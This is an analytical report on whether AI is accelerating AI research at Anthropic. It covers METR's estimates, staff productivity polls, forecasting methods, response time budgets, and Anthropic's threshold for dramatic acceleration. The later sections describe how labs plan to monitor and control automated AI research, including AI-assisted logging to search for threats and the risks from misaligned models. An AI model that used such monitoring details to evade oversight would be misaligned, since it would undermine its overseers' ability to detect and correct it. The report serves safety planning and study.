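| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column hardly changes because two effects cancel out. In the top row, researchers produce eight times the code in a third of the time, so coding must have become extremely fast, but code adds little on its own. In the bottom row, coding has sped up much less, but researchers have shifted most of their time to it and gain more from it.

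This happens only near an eightfold rise. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. For that increase, the same equations give a speed-up of 3.7 if the elasticity is 0.5 and 12 if it is 2. Within a few months, code output went from a fairly informative indicator to one consistent with almost any view of how fast research is going.

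Even the eightfold figure should be reduced. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, developers who could use AI wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task. If the same is true at Anthropic, eight times as many lines would cover only about 4.4 times as many tasks. Kwa combined this adjustment with the assumption that AI helps less with important code and estimated a speed-up of 1.8 to 2.1 times. Some of the new code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of all the dependencies between tasks in a project, which nobody would have bothered to write by hand. A reader who commented on Kwa's post described the same thing in product development, where a team could test many more ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

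Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. The model includes only coding agents, so the estimate would be higher if AI also helps with reading, planning and writing.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, the figure for Mythos 5 was half that. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

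People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. METR showed this in a randomised trial in early 2025, which Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks, most of which would take an hour or two, from their own to-do lists. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on it, and the developers recorded their screens while they worked. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed that it had made them 20% more productive.

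In its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI, and it is weak evidence of how useful the models of late 2026 are. It also doesn't refute the twelvefold figure by itself, because the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4, and 12 divided by 1.4 is still more than 8.

The choice of tasks is probably a bigger source of error. Suppose an engineer spends one hour using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken 12 hours by hand. The engineer can honestly report a twelvefold gain. But if the dashboard was worth only two hours of work, which is why nobody had built it before, the real gain was twofold.

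METR could not run such a trial with newer models because, as Kwa notes, developers had become too unwilling to work without AI. Their reluctance suggests that AI helps them, but it also ruled out the best way to measure how much. Even if a trial went ahead, developers might hold back the tasks on which they most want AI, and the trial would then underestimate the gain. METR's *Notes* describes one alternative, in which METR tried to find an upper limit on the gain by analyzing 5,305 transcripts of its own staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Comparing a new model with an older one, as METR did with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, also avoids asking anyone to work without AI.

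Anthropic had already relied partly on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that the risks from automated research were low. In May, METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and cited its own trial as a sign of how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for a possible large speed-up before AI fully automates research.

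Clearer survey questions would help. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as one where the company would be just as happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Mythos Preview had produced a gain this large at Anthropic, although the median answer in Anthropic's survey was fourfold.

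Even a correct figure for researchers overstates the gain for research, because experiments also need computing power, and AI assistance does not supply more chips. Kwa uses an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = (researcher speed)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

If compute stayed constant, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of research. The next table applies the formula to several estimates. The lowest comes from *My picture of the present in AI*, which was written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and covers only engineering work.

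| Estimate for 2026 | Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI*, early in the year | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Kwa, second quarter | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's survey, March | 4 times | 2.1 times |
| Anthropic's polls, October | 12 times | 3.9 times |

The polls imply that AI alone makes research almost four times as fast. That is above the top of METR's range for the speed-up from all causes, so most of the speed-up that staff reported can't be making the models improve faster. Kwa's much lower estimate matches the factor of 1.7 calculated from METR's figures, although the exponents in the formula are rough guesses.

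### AI-led research, efficiency and research tests

Anthropic also estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps to have almost fully automated it by the end of that year.

These dates depend heavily on the assumed curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-curve through the same two points reaches it in October 2026. The ratings also come from Anthropic's own models, and they measure how much of the work AI leads, not how valuable that work is. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and McCandlish summarised METR as believing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions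 to training on its own. The share led by AI could therefore keep rising while the speed of research still depends on a few human decisions.

Algorithmic efficiency measures research progress more directly. It is the factor by which better methods reduce the computing power needed for the same result. A company can estimate it by training small models with last year's method and this year's, then comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. If better methods used to cut the required compute threefold a year and research then doubles its pace, the yearly cut becomes ninefold, because two threefold cuts now fit into one year.

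An efficiency record can show faster research before anyone trains a large model, and it never saturates. But some methods help only at large scale, where a company can't afford to repeat a run just to measure the difference. METR saw Anthropic's figures for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but its main published findings include none of them. METR has also looked for public substitutes, such as the contributions of people and agents to a contest for training a small language model quickly, and the rate of new discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These substitutes leave out whatever companies choose not to publish.

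Tests of research skill measure what a model could contribute, which may be much more than a company is getting from it. When Anthropic tested how much its models could speed up training code, Claude Opus 4 reached about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52 times in April 2026. Tom's Hardware also reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. That rate cannot rise another 50 points because it is capped at 100%, which is why Anthropic's tests became less useful just as the acceleration was taking hold.

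Both tests cover engineering, and Anthropic said in April that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests judgement. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model chooses the experiments and draws the conclusions, while the same coding agent always does the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best recruited expert on each task, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If all of Anthropic's experiments became 2.3 times as efficient, Greenblatt's formula would make research about 1.5 times as fast even if nobody worked any faster. It is very uncertain whether they would, since results from eight tasks with outside experts may be a poor guide to the choices that Anthropic's own researchers face. But TasteVal is one of the few indicators here that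 people outside a company can measure.

### Does real work keep up with the benchmarks?

The best evidence against a large speed-up comes from Ramez Naam, who found that agents at OpenAI and Google are far behind the benchmark trend on real work, and that the gap at OpenAI is widening. If agents are hardly becoming more reliable at the work researchers give them, they are unlikely to be doubling the pace of research.

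One reply is that an agent can save time without being reliable. The next table uses OpenAI's success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. It assumes a person spends 20 minutes explaining each task and checking the result, and redoes every failed task from scratch.

| Task and month | Agent's success rate | Person's average time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours, March | 23% | 2 h 39 min | 1.1 times |
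| 3 hours, October | 46% | 1 h 57 min | 1.5 times |
| 6 hours, March | 13% | 5 h 33 min | 1.1 times |
| 6 hours, October | 35% | 4 h 14 min | 1.4 times |

The 80% time horizon fitted to the same data barely rose, so people who use agents can gain substantially even when the agents appear stagnant at 80% reliability.

The calculation depends on how long checking takes. If explaining and reviewing a six-hour task takes two hours instead of 20 minutes, the speed-up in October almost disappears. METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs by recent agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests, which suggests that review can be a real burden. Benchmarks leave out this burden, and Naam's argument is strongest where the burden is greatest.

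Usage data have their own bias, because people give agents harder work as the agents improve. Suppose agents' success rate rises from 30% to 60% on routine three-hour tasks and from 10% to 30% on difficult ones. If routine tasks meanwhile fall from 80% to 20% of requests, the overall success rate rises only from 26% to 36%. Sorting tasks by length, as OpenAI does, doesn't remove this bias, because two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

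Naam's data also come from OpenAI and Google, while METR's estimate is for Anthropic, so both could be right about different companies. But METR shares part of the concern, and lists the AECI's focus on tasks that are easy to check as one reason its estimate might be too high. A company could test this by saving a random sample of its researchers' requests, giving them to each new model, and asking the researchers who made them to judge the results and record how long the checking took. Nobody outside the company could run this test, because only the company has the requests.

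## How well do forecasts anticipate sudden changes?

The acceleration shown in METR's figures from inside Anthropic began about a year before METR published them. A good forecast could have provided warning before it began. Forecasters have predicted benchmark scores a year ahead fairly well, but they have mostly missed changes in the pace of progress, usually by underestimating progress.

### Three kinds of forecast

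The simplest forecasting method is to extend a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extends its estimate of 0.55 capability units a year to October 2028, which gives a gain of 1.65 units, or about three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This method doesn't require a theory of why AI improves, but it assumes that whatever drives the trend will continue at the same rate. According to the paper, this assumption could fail if growth in training compute slows or if AI speeds up AI research.

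A causal forecast models these drivers separately. The forecaster estimates how fast computing power and algorithms are improving, how much each contributes, and how much AI speeds up the research, then calculates the result. This method can predict an acceleration before it shows up in any score, but several of the estimates it needs are guesses.

In judgemental forecasting, people weigh all kinds of evidence and state a probability. Tournaments collect these forecasts, combine them (often by taking the median) and score them once the outcome is known. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of roughly 20%. Pooling forecasts cancels out individual mistakes but not shared ones, which are likely in AI forecasting because most forecasters look at the same few charts.

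### Leaving room for a break

Suppose an index has risen by 14 points a year, and a forecaster wants to predict next year's gain. Past scatter around that trend suggests a forecast error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The table compares a forecast that extends the trend with one that also allows a 20% chance that the pace doubles at the start of the year.

| | Trend only | 80% trend holds, 20% trend doubles |
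|---|---|---|
| Median gain | 14 points | 15 points |
| 90% range | 10 to 18 points | 10 to 30 points |
| Chance of gaining 20 points or more | 1% | 21% |

The two forecasters' medians are nearly the same, so reporting only the medians would hide their disagreement. If the 20% chance of a break is right, the trend forecaster's "90%" range will contain the result only 72% of the time, and every miss caused by a break will be in the same direction.

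The 20% is hard to choose. The ECI data used to date the 2024 acceleration cover four years and contain one well-documented break, which suggests a chance of around 25% each year. But with only one event, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to about 70%. Even a poor guess in that range is better than using zero, as a pure trend forecast does.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* made a forecast without such an allowance by extending the trend in frontier models as of September 2024. The following year's models came out slightly above the line. All the models that set new highs after that date were reasoning models. The researchers chose the date because it was about the worst possible time to make a forecast, so the small error is somewhat reassuring.

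However, a small error on the index can be a large error in hours. A forecaster who had relied on the slope from before the 2024 break, 0.352 units a year, would have been 0.34 units too low after a year at the new pace. By the paper's conversion formula, this would underestimate the time horizon by a factor of about 3.5. The paper's 95% interval for the overall trend, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, has the same weakness as the left-hand column of the table. The slope since the break, 0.689, is just outside that interval.

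### A forecast for January 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test of trend forecasting for agents. They first fit a straight line to the Elo ratings of frontier models over time, then fit an S-curve that converts a model's Elo rating into a benchmark score. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

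Suppose Elo ratings rise by 100 points a year from 1,300, a rating of 1,350 corresponds to a benchmark score of 50%, and the S-curve linking ratings to scores is fairly steep. The predicted scores for three successive years might be 27%, 73% and 95%. The benchmark score would jump and then rise more slowly, even though the Elo rating rose steadily. Forecasting the rating first and then converting it to a score can therefore anticipate a sudden rise in the score, but not a change in how fast Elo ratings rise.

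Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, using the same expanding-window validation that Epoch AI used to compare growth curves. Predicting a model's Elo rating from its release date, and then its benchmark score from that rating, gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for frontier models, compared with 12.5 points for predicting the score directly from the date. Replacing Elo with a summary of the model's results on other benchmarks lowered the error to 8.2 points. They still chose Elo because nearly every public frontier model has a rating.

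This backtest is limited evidence about the accuracy of year-ahead forecasts for agents, because its six benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and following instructions rather than long tasks with tools, and some of its test periods were as short as two months.

Each agent benchmark had two forecasts where possible. The low one assumed a simple scaffold with at most 50 messages per attempt, and the high one assumed the best publicly known set-up. The gap in performance between the two set-ups was already large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired about 33% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

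| Benchmark | Low forecast, January 2026 | High forecast, January 2026 | When the high forecast reaches 90% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was close. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the score passed 90% within about a month of the predicted date. Progress on Cybench was probably faster than predicted. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the challenges in September 2025, but it had ten attempts at each, so the comparison with the predicted 66% is rough.

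The forecast's success on SWE-bench Verified is limited evidence about the pace of AI, because the same gain in capability raises the score less near the top of a benchmark. On an S-curve, the gap between 81% and 87% represents as much capability as the gap between 50% and 61%. The choice of scaffold also affected the forecasts more than most errors in the trend could. The low forecast reached 90% in January 2028, almost two years after the high one.

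Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The interval's width of nearly eight years reflects how little data they had, but almost any outcome would fall inside it, so it can't help anyone plan. They warned that all their forecasts might underestimate progress because they left out the effect of reasoning models.

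### Models of the causes

The AI Futures Model (an analysis listed with 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*) is the best-known attempt to forecast acceleration from its causes. It uses METR's time horizons to estimate when AI could take over all the coding at an AI company. It then calculates how much automated coding and better choices of experiments would speed up research, which would in turn produce better AI. Each new improvement is harder to find than the last, which slows this loop.

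Acceleration can enter such a model through the feedback from AI to research, or through the time horizon itself if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the horizon is 5 hours and AI needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, to take over coding. That requires 8.6 doublings, which take 4.3 years at a constant six months each. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same doublings take three years, and the horizon becomes infinite after five years. A few years of noisy data can't easily distinguish a 10% reduction per doubling from none, but the choice between them moves the forecast date by more than a year.

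Such models therefore produce very different dates. METR's simple model, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, predicts that AI will automate about 99% of AI research and development in around 2032. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data makes nearly full automation plausible by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Model's update for the first quarter of 2026 moved its dates about a year and a half earlier, largely because time horizons were growing faster than its developers had assumed. A shift of that size in three months suggests that the dates depend heavily on the latest few AI models.

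The speed-ups in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research, are easier to check than its dates, provided the same quantities are compared. Zvi Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario, based on METR's finding that the pace of progress has doubled. But METR's doubling includes faster progress from all causes, while the scenario's speed-ups include only what AI adds to algorithmic progress. METR's figures imply that AI itself contributes a factor of about 1.7, which would put Anthropic less far ahead than Mowshowitz calculates.

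### What experts expected of 2026

On January 14, 2026, the best time horizon was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and raised the guess to over 100 hours.

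This error did not require a new break in the trend. On the data available in mid-January, time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but roughly every 109 days since 2024. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 gives a time horizon of 20 hours by the end of 2026 at the slower pace and about 62 hours at the faster one. Cotra knew that the recent pace might be faster and raised the median from just under 20 hours to 24 to allow for it. A forecast that gave each pace equal weight would have had a much longer upper tail, with 62 hours well within it. With METR's revised tasks, published later in January, the recent doubling time was 89 days, which gives about 110 hours, close to Cotra's second guess.

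Cotra's first forecast will be hard to grade precisely, because METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours by the spring. Cotra also suspects that long software projects divide into parts that agents can do separately. If so, an agent that can complete 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, and its time horizon could rise sharply without a comparable increase in skill.

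Other forecasters changed their minds at about the same time. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both done significantly better than expected. Greenblatt now predicted that, by the end of 2026, agents would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% time horizon of only hours or days. This difference is far larger than the disagreement between most forecasters, and a single number for "AI progress" would hide it.

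METR's November report then surprised many people who had followed the subject closely. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The nearest first-hand source for this range, Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI*, puts the speed-up at "more like 1.15x or 1.2x" and does not mention 1.3. Its figure is an estimate of the speed-up from AI assistance alone at the start of April, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and not a forecast for the year.

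Greenblatt uses a small causal model in which better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. By the earlier formula for research speed, engineers who are 1.6 times as fast make research at most about 1.3 times as fast. If algorithms provide 70% of progress and the rest continues as before, the overall pace is 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3, or about 1.2 times the old one. On the same assumptions, doubling the overall pace would require AI to make researchers five times as fast.

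Greenblatt's estimate may therefore have been about right for April and METR's for October, if AI's contribution grew quickly in between. Some of the warning signs were public. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Anyone who treated Greenblatt's estimate of the present as a forecast for the year would have missed that growth, because a causal model's output depends on inputs that someone has to keep updating.

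### How to score a forecaster

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, isn't enough by itself, because someone who gives every question the historical average can be well calibrated and useless. The usual remedy is a score that also rewards being confident and right. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is

(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 20% scores 0.04 if nothing happens and 0.64 if the event occurs.

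This score is "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If the true chance is 20%, saying 20% gives an average score of 0.16, saying 0% gives 0.20 and saying 50% gives 0.25. The plain distance between p and x isn't proper. Saying 20% gives an average distance of 0.32 and saying 0% gives 0.20, so this measure rewards forecasters for ruling out rare events.

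Proper scoring takes too long to show which forecasters to trust on breaks in a trend, because breaks are rare. Suppose the pace of AI changes abruptly in one year out of five on average. One forecaster correctly gives a 20% chance every year, and another always says 5%. The second forecaster gets the better score in each year without a break, and still has a 38% chance of being ahead overall after 10 years, 21% after 20, and 10% after 50.

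Adding questions to a forecasting tournament may reveal little more about how well forecasters anticipate sudden changes, because one cause can affect many of the outcomes. If a tournament asks about 50 benchmarks in one year and a new training method raises scores on all of them, the 50 answers are little more than one test of whether anyone foresaw the jump. Forecasters who did well in a year without sudden changes may just be good at extending trends.

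Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Both groups predicted the 2025 results about equally well. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People whose long-term forecasts differ by decades can agree about next year's scores because they disagree about what happens after the scores go up. A good one-year record is therefore weak evidence of which group is right about an acceleration.

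Longer-range forecasts have been less accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, gave 2.3%. AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, as the trend forecasters of 2024 did, although this result doesn't prove poor calibration, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen.

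Conditional questions are a more promising use of expert judgement. In a pilot study with the same institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely a rapid acceleration from automated AI research would be, given various hypothetical test results. For example, if people raise their estimate from 10% to 40% after learning that agents have passed a test, they consider that result about six times as likely in a world where the acceleration is coming as in one where it isn't. Tests that would change estimates this much are worth running often, because they give better warning than tests that would leave estimates unchanged. Eighteen people are too few to give reliable probabilities, but their answers can show where experts disagree before the evidence arrives.

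Greenblatt's response to Anthropic's staff survey, published by Redwood Research, was a conditional forecast of this kind. He promised in the title to "radically shorten" his timelines if Mythos Preview had really made employees four times as productive. Readers therefore know in advance which measurement would change the forecast and can update it themselves.

### Forecasting from failures

All these methods forecast overall measures, such as a score, a time horizon or a speed of progress. *Towards Tractable and High-Resolution Agent Capability Forecasting* instead proposes to forecast why agents fail. People and language models would read transcripts of agents at work and label each failure, for example as losing track of the goal, misusing a tool or trusting false information. Analysts would then plot how often each kind of failure occurs in successive frontier models and extend the trends.

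The next table shows why this might reveal a coming jump, using two invented agents that complete almost the same share of tasks. Each type of failure ruins a given share of tasks, independently of the others.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Loses track of the goal | 60% | 31% |
| Misuses a tool | 10% | 31% |
| Trusts false information | 10% | 31% |
| Tasks completed now | 32% | 33% |
| Tasks completed if it never lost track of the goal | 81% | 48% |

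A single improvement in training could more than double Agent A's success rate, while Agent B would need several. Their total scores don't show this difference. The calculation shows how big the jump could be, but not when it will happen. It may also overestimate the jump, since an agent that used to give up early may run into new problems once it gets further.

Under the proposal, experts could rank tasks by difficulty so that analysts can predict the hardest level agents will reach. Analysts could also predict how many steps of a task agents will complete, but this has the same weakness as the partial scores discussed earlier, because one hard step can keep an agent from reaching the later ones.

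So far, the evidence for forecasting from failures is indirect. The proposal sets out a research plan and reports no results. The plan is to test the method on past models, compare its forecasts with those based on ordinary benchmarks, and register predictions before new models come out. Two of the difficulties it lists are that it is hard to get a program to label failures reliably, and that current agents do poorly on most of the proposed measures, which leaves little variation to learn from.

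Individual cases suggest that failures contain useful information. The Gomoku agent that kept blocking its opponent was one program change away from winning, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored low on one research task largely because it stopped too early. But in Howe's small models, slow improvement before a skill appeared did not predict when it would appear. People also explained the Gomoku and Claude failures after seeing them, which is much easier than predicting which failure the next model will overcome.

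## Is there enough time to respond after a warning?

A warning from a forecast or a detector is useful only if people can act on it before the new ability arrives. The faster pace that METR measured at Anthropic began around October 2025, but the company didn't decide until November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Its plan for that situation is better security, closer monitoring and outside review, with no automatic slowdown. By November 2026, several laws required companies to report incidents quickly, but hardly any required them to report a sudden gain in ability.

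### A time budget

A response has six steps. The pace of progress changes, someone tests a model that shows the change, an alarm sounds, analysts work out what happened, someone with authority decides what to do, and the action takes effect. AI keeps improving throughout, so each step uses up some of the lead time.

The table shows how much time horizons would grow during these steps, starting from the 89-day doubling time that METR estimated in January 2026. Detection takes 75 days, the middle of the two-to-three-month range from the simulations described earlier. Diagnosis takes 78 days, the length of METR's investigation at Anthropic. The decision takes 12 days, the time between the end of that investigation and Anthropic's announcement. The 90 days for action are an assumption.

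| Point reached | Days since the change | Growth at the old pace | Growth if the pace has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 75 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Diagnosis complete | 153 | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| Decision | 165 | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| Action takes effect | 255 | 7.3 times | 53 times |

This estimate is calculated from an old trend, not measured, and a horizon 11 times longer does not make a model 11 times as dangerous.

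A plan made for the old pace can fail when progress speeds up. Suppose a dangerous ability requires a time horizon eight times as long as today's, or three doublings. At the old pace that takes 267 days, so a 255-day response finishes with 12 days to spare. If progress is now twice as fast, the ability arrives after 134 days, before the diagnosis is complete.

Doing the steps in parallel saves more time than slightly speeding up any one of them. If engineers start preparing safeguards when the alarm sounds, without waiting for a diagnosis, the total falls to 165 days, though they will sometimes be working on a false alarm. If data from inside the company also cut detection to 30 days, the total would fall to 120 days, just within the limit.

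### Margins below a threshold

Companies can also account for the delay by setting their alert threshold below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. The margin has to cover growth until the next test and during the response. The next table shows this margin for a danger level of 100 hours, again with 90 days to act.

| Time between tests | Alert level at the old pace | Alert level if the pace has doubled |
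|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39 hours | 15 hours |
| 90 days | 25 hours | 6 hours |
| 180 days | 12 hours | 1.5 hours |

If tests ran every six months and the pace of progress doubled, the alert would have to be set at 1.5 hours, a level frontier models passed in 2025. An alert that early gives little information about when the danger will arrive. Frequent testing keeps the margin small enough for the alert to be useful.

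Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, used a fixed margin. Anthropic tested models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or every three months, and aimed for a sixfold buffer below each threshold. In the worst case, a model just outside the buffer at one test would have four times the effective compute by the next, leaving only a factor of 1.5 before the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives ninefold annual growth in effective compute as an example baseline. At that rate, effective compute would grow by the remaining factor of 1.5 in 67 days, or in 34 days at twice the pace.

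Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 and lengthened the three-month interval to six because teams working to the three-month deadline had put frequent testing ahead of better testing, and one round still finished three days late. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledged that its methods could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold. It considered the risk small while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later.

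It is now less certain that capabilities improve smoothly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists sudden changes in capability with scale among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned AI. A single large enough jump between two tests can exceed the whole margin allowed between them, however carefully the company has calculated that margin.

Anthropic's current policy has no fixed buffer. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. It also has to publish an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. That deadline runs from the determination, so it doesn't limit how long the company can take to detect and diagnose the change.

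### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably results from automating AI research. The policy sets these conditions for it:

- "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with both the expected rate and the fastest extended rate seen without significant help from AI
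- it is plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", as opposed to factors such as more staff or computing power
- continuing the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration"

A doubling means two years of baseline progress in one year, and an "extended" rate lasts for at least three generations of models. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count, because it may not double the rate of progress.

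The argument that Anthropic has crossed the threshold is that METR's findings meet all three conditions: the pace has doubled, AI is the main cause, and no bottleneck is in sight. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, read METR's report alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

Anthropic may even have crossed the threshold before the end of the summer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already passed the threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) adds that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of the report implied an acceleration of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking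 that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. A rule with a single cut-off depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2, even though that difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates.

Anthropic's public position changed within about two weeks. In its share prospectus of October 26, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called that judgment uncertain. The next day, in another amendment to the prospectus, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress.

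These last two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling. This is sensible in a warning system, since benchmark scores lag behind the research that produces them, but it also makes the decision hard to check. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify the future models or the size or date of the expected acceleration, and that Anthropic's forecasts were among the material METR could not publish.

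Anthropic also changed the definition while the evidence was building up. In April it clarified that the doubling referred to progress, not researchers' productivity. On July 8, a week before the date its August report covers, it excluded cases in which AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays constant or slows. This is reasonable if the aim is to detect runaway improvement, but it means outsiders can't treat the threshold as a trigger fixed well in advance.

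### What happens when a company crosses the line

Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' goals and behaviour, and run an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats. It also aims for its own testers to become better at getting around its safeguards than all participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists these among the steps Anthropic commits to regardless of what its competitors do, although the policy describes the goals in the underlying roadmap as public targets, not hard commitments.

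Anthropic has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, under which a developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that neither top-tier states nor its own executives could steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because it thinks that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

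The policy commits Anthropic to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. It also commits Anthropic to delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and that Anthropic's own protections are weaker. The first condition is hard to meet because OpenAI's best public model is roughly level with Anthropic's, and the second requires information about competitors that Anthropic may not have. Anthropic can still choose to pause in other circumstances.

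The outside review may also be delayed. Anthropic must arrange one when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that it concludes has crossed the research threshold. The November decision was based on future models, and Anthropic had just judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, so it is unclear which model, if any, now triggers the requirement. Once a review starts, the reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment.

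OpenAI and Google DeepMind have different triggers and responses.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for faster research | Progress doubles, or the company expects it to | A generation of progress takes a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | AI use has made progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Testing | Risk reports every 3–6 months, with extra analyses | Frequent automated tests, with deeper ones where needed | Regular tests, with an alert level below the threshold |
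| Main response | Security, monitoring and outside review | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Safety review before large-scale internal use |

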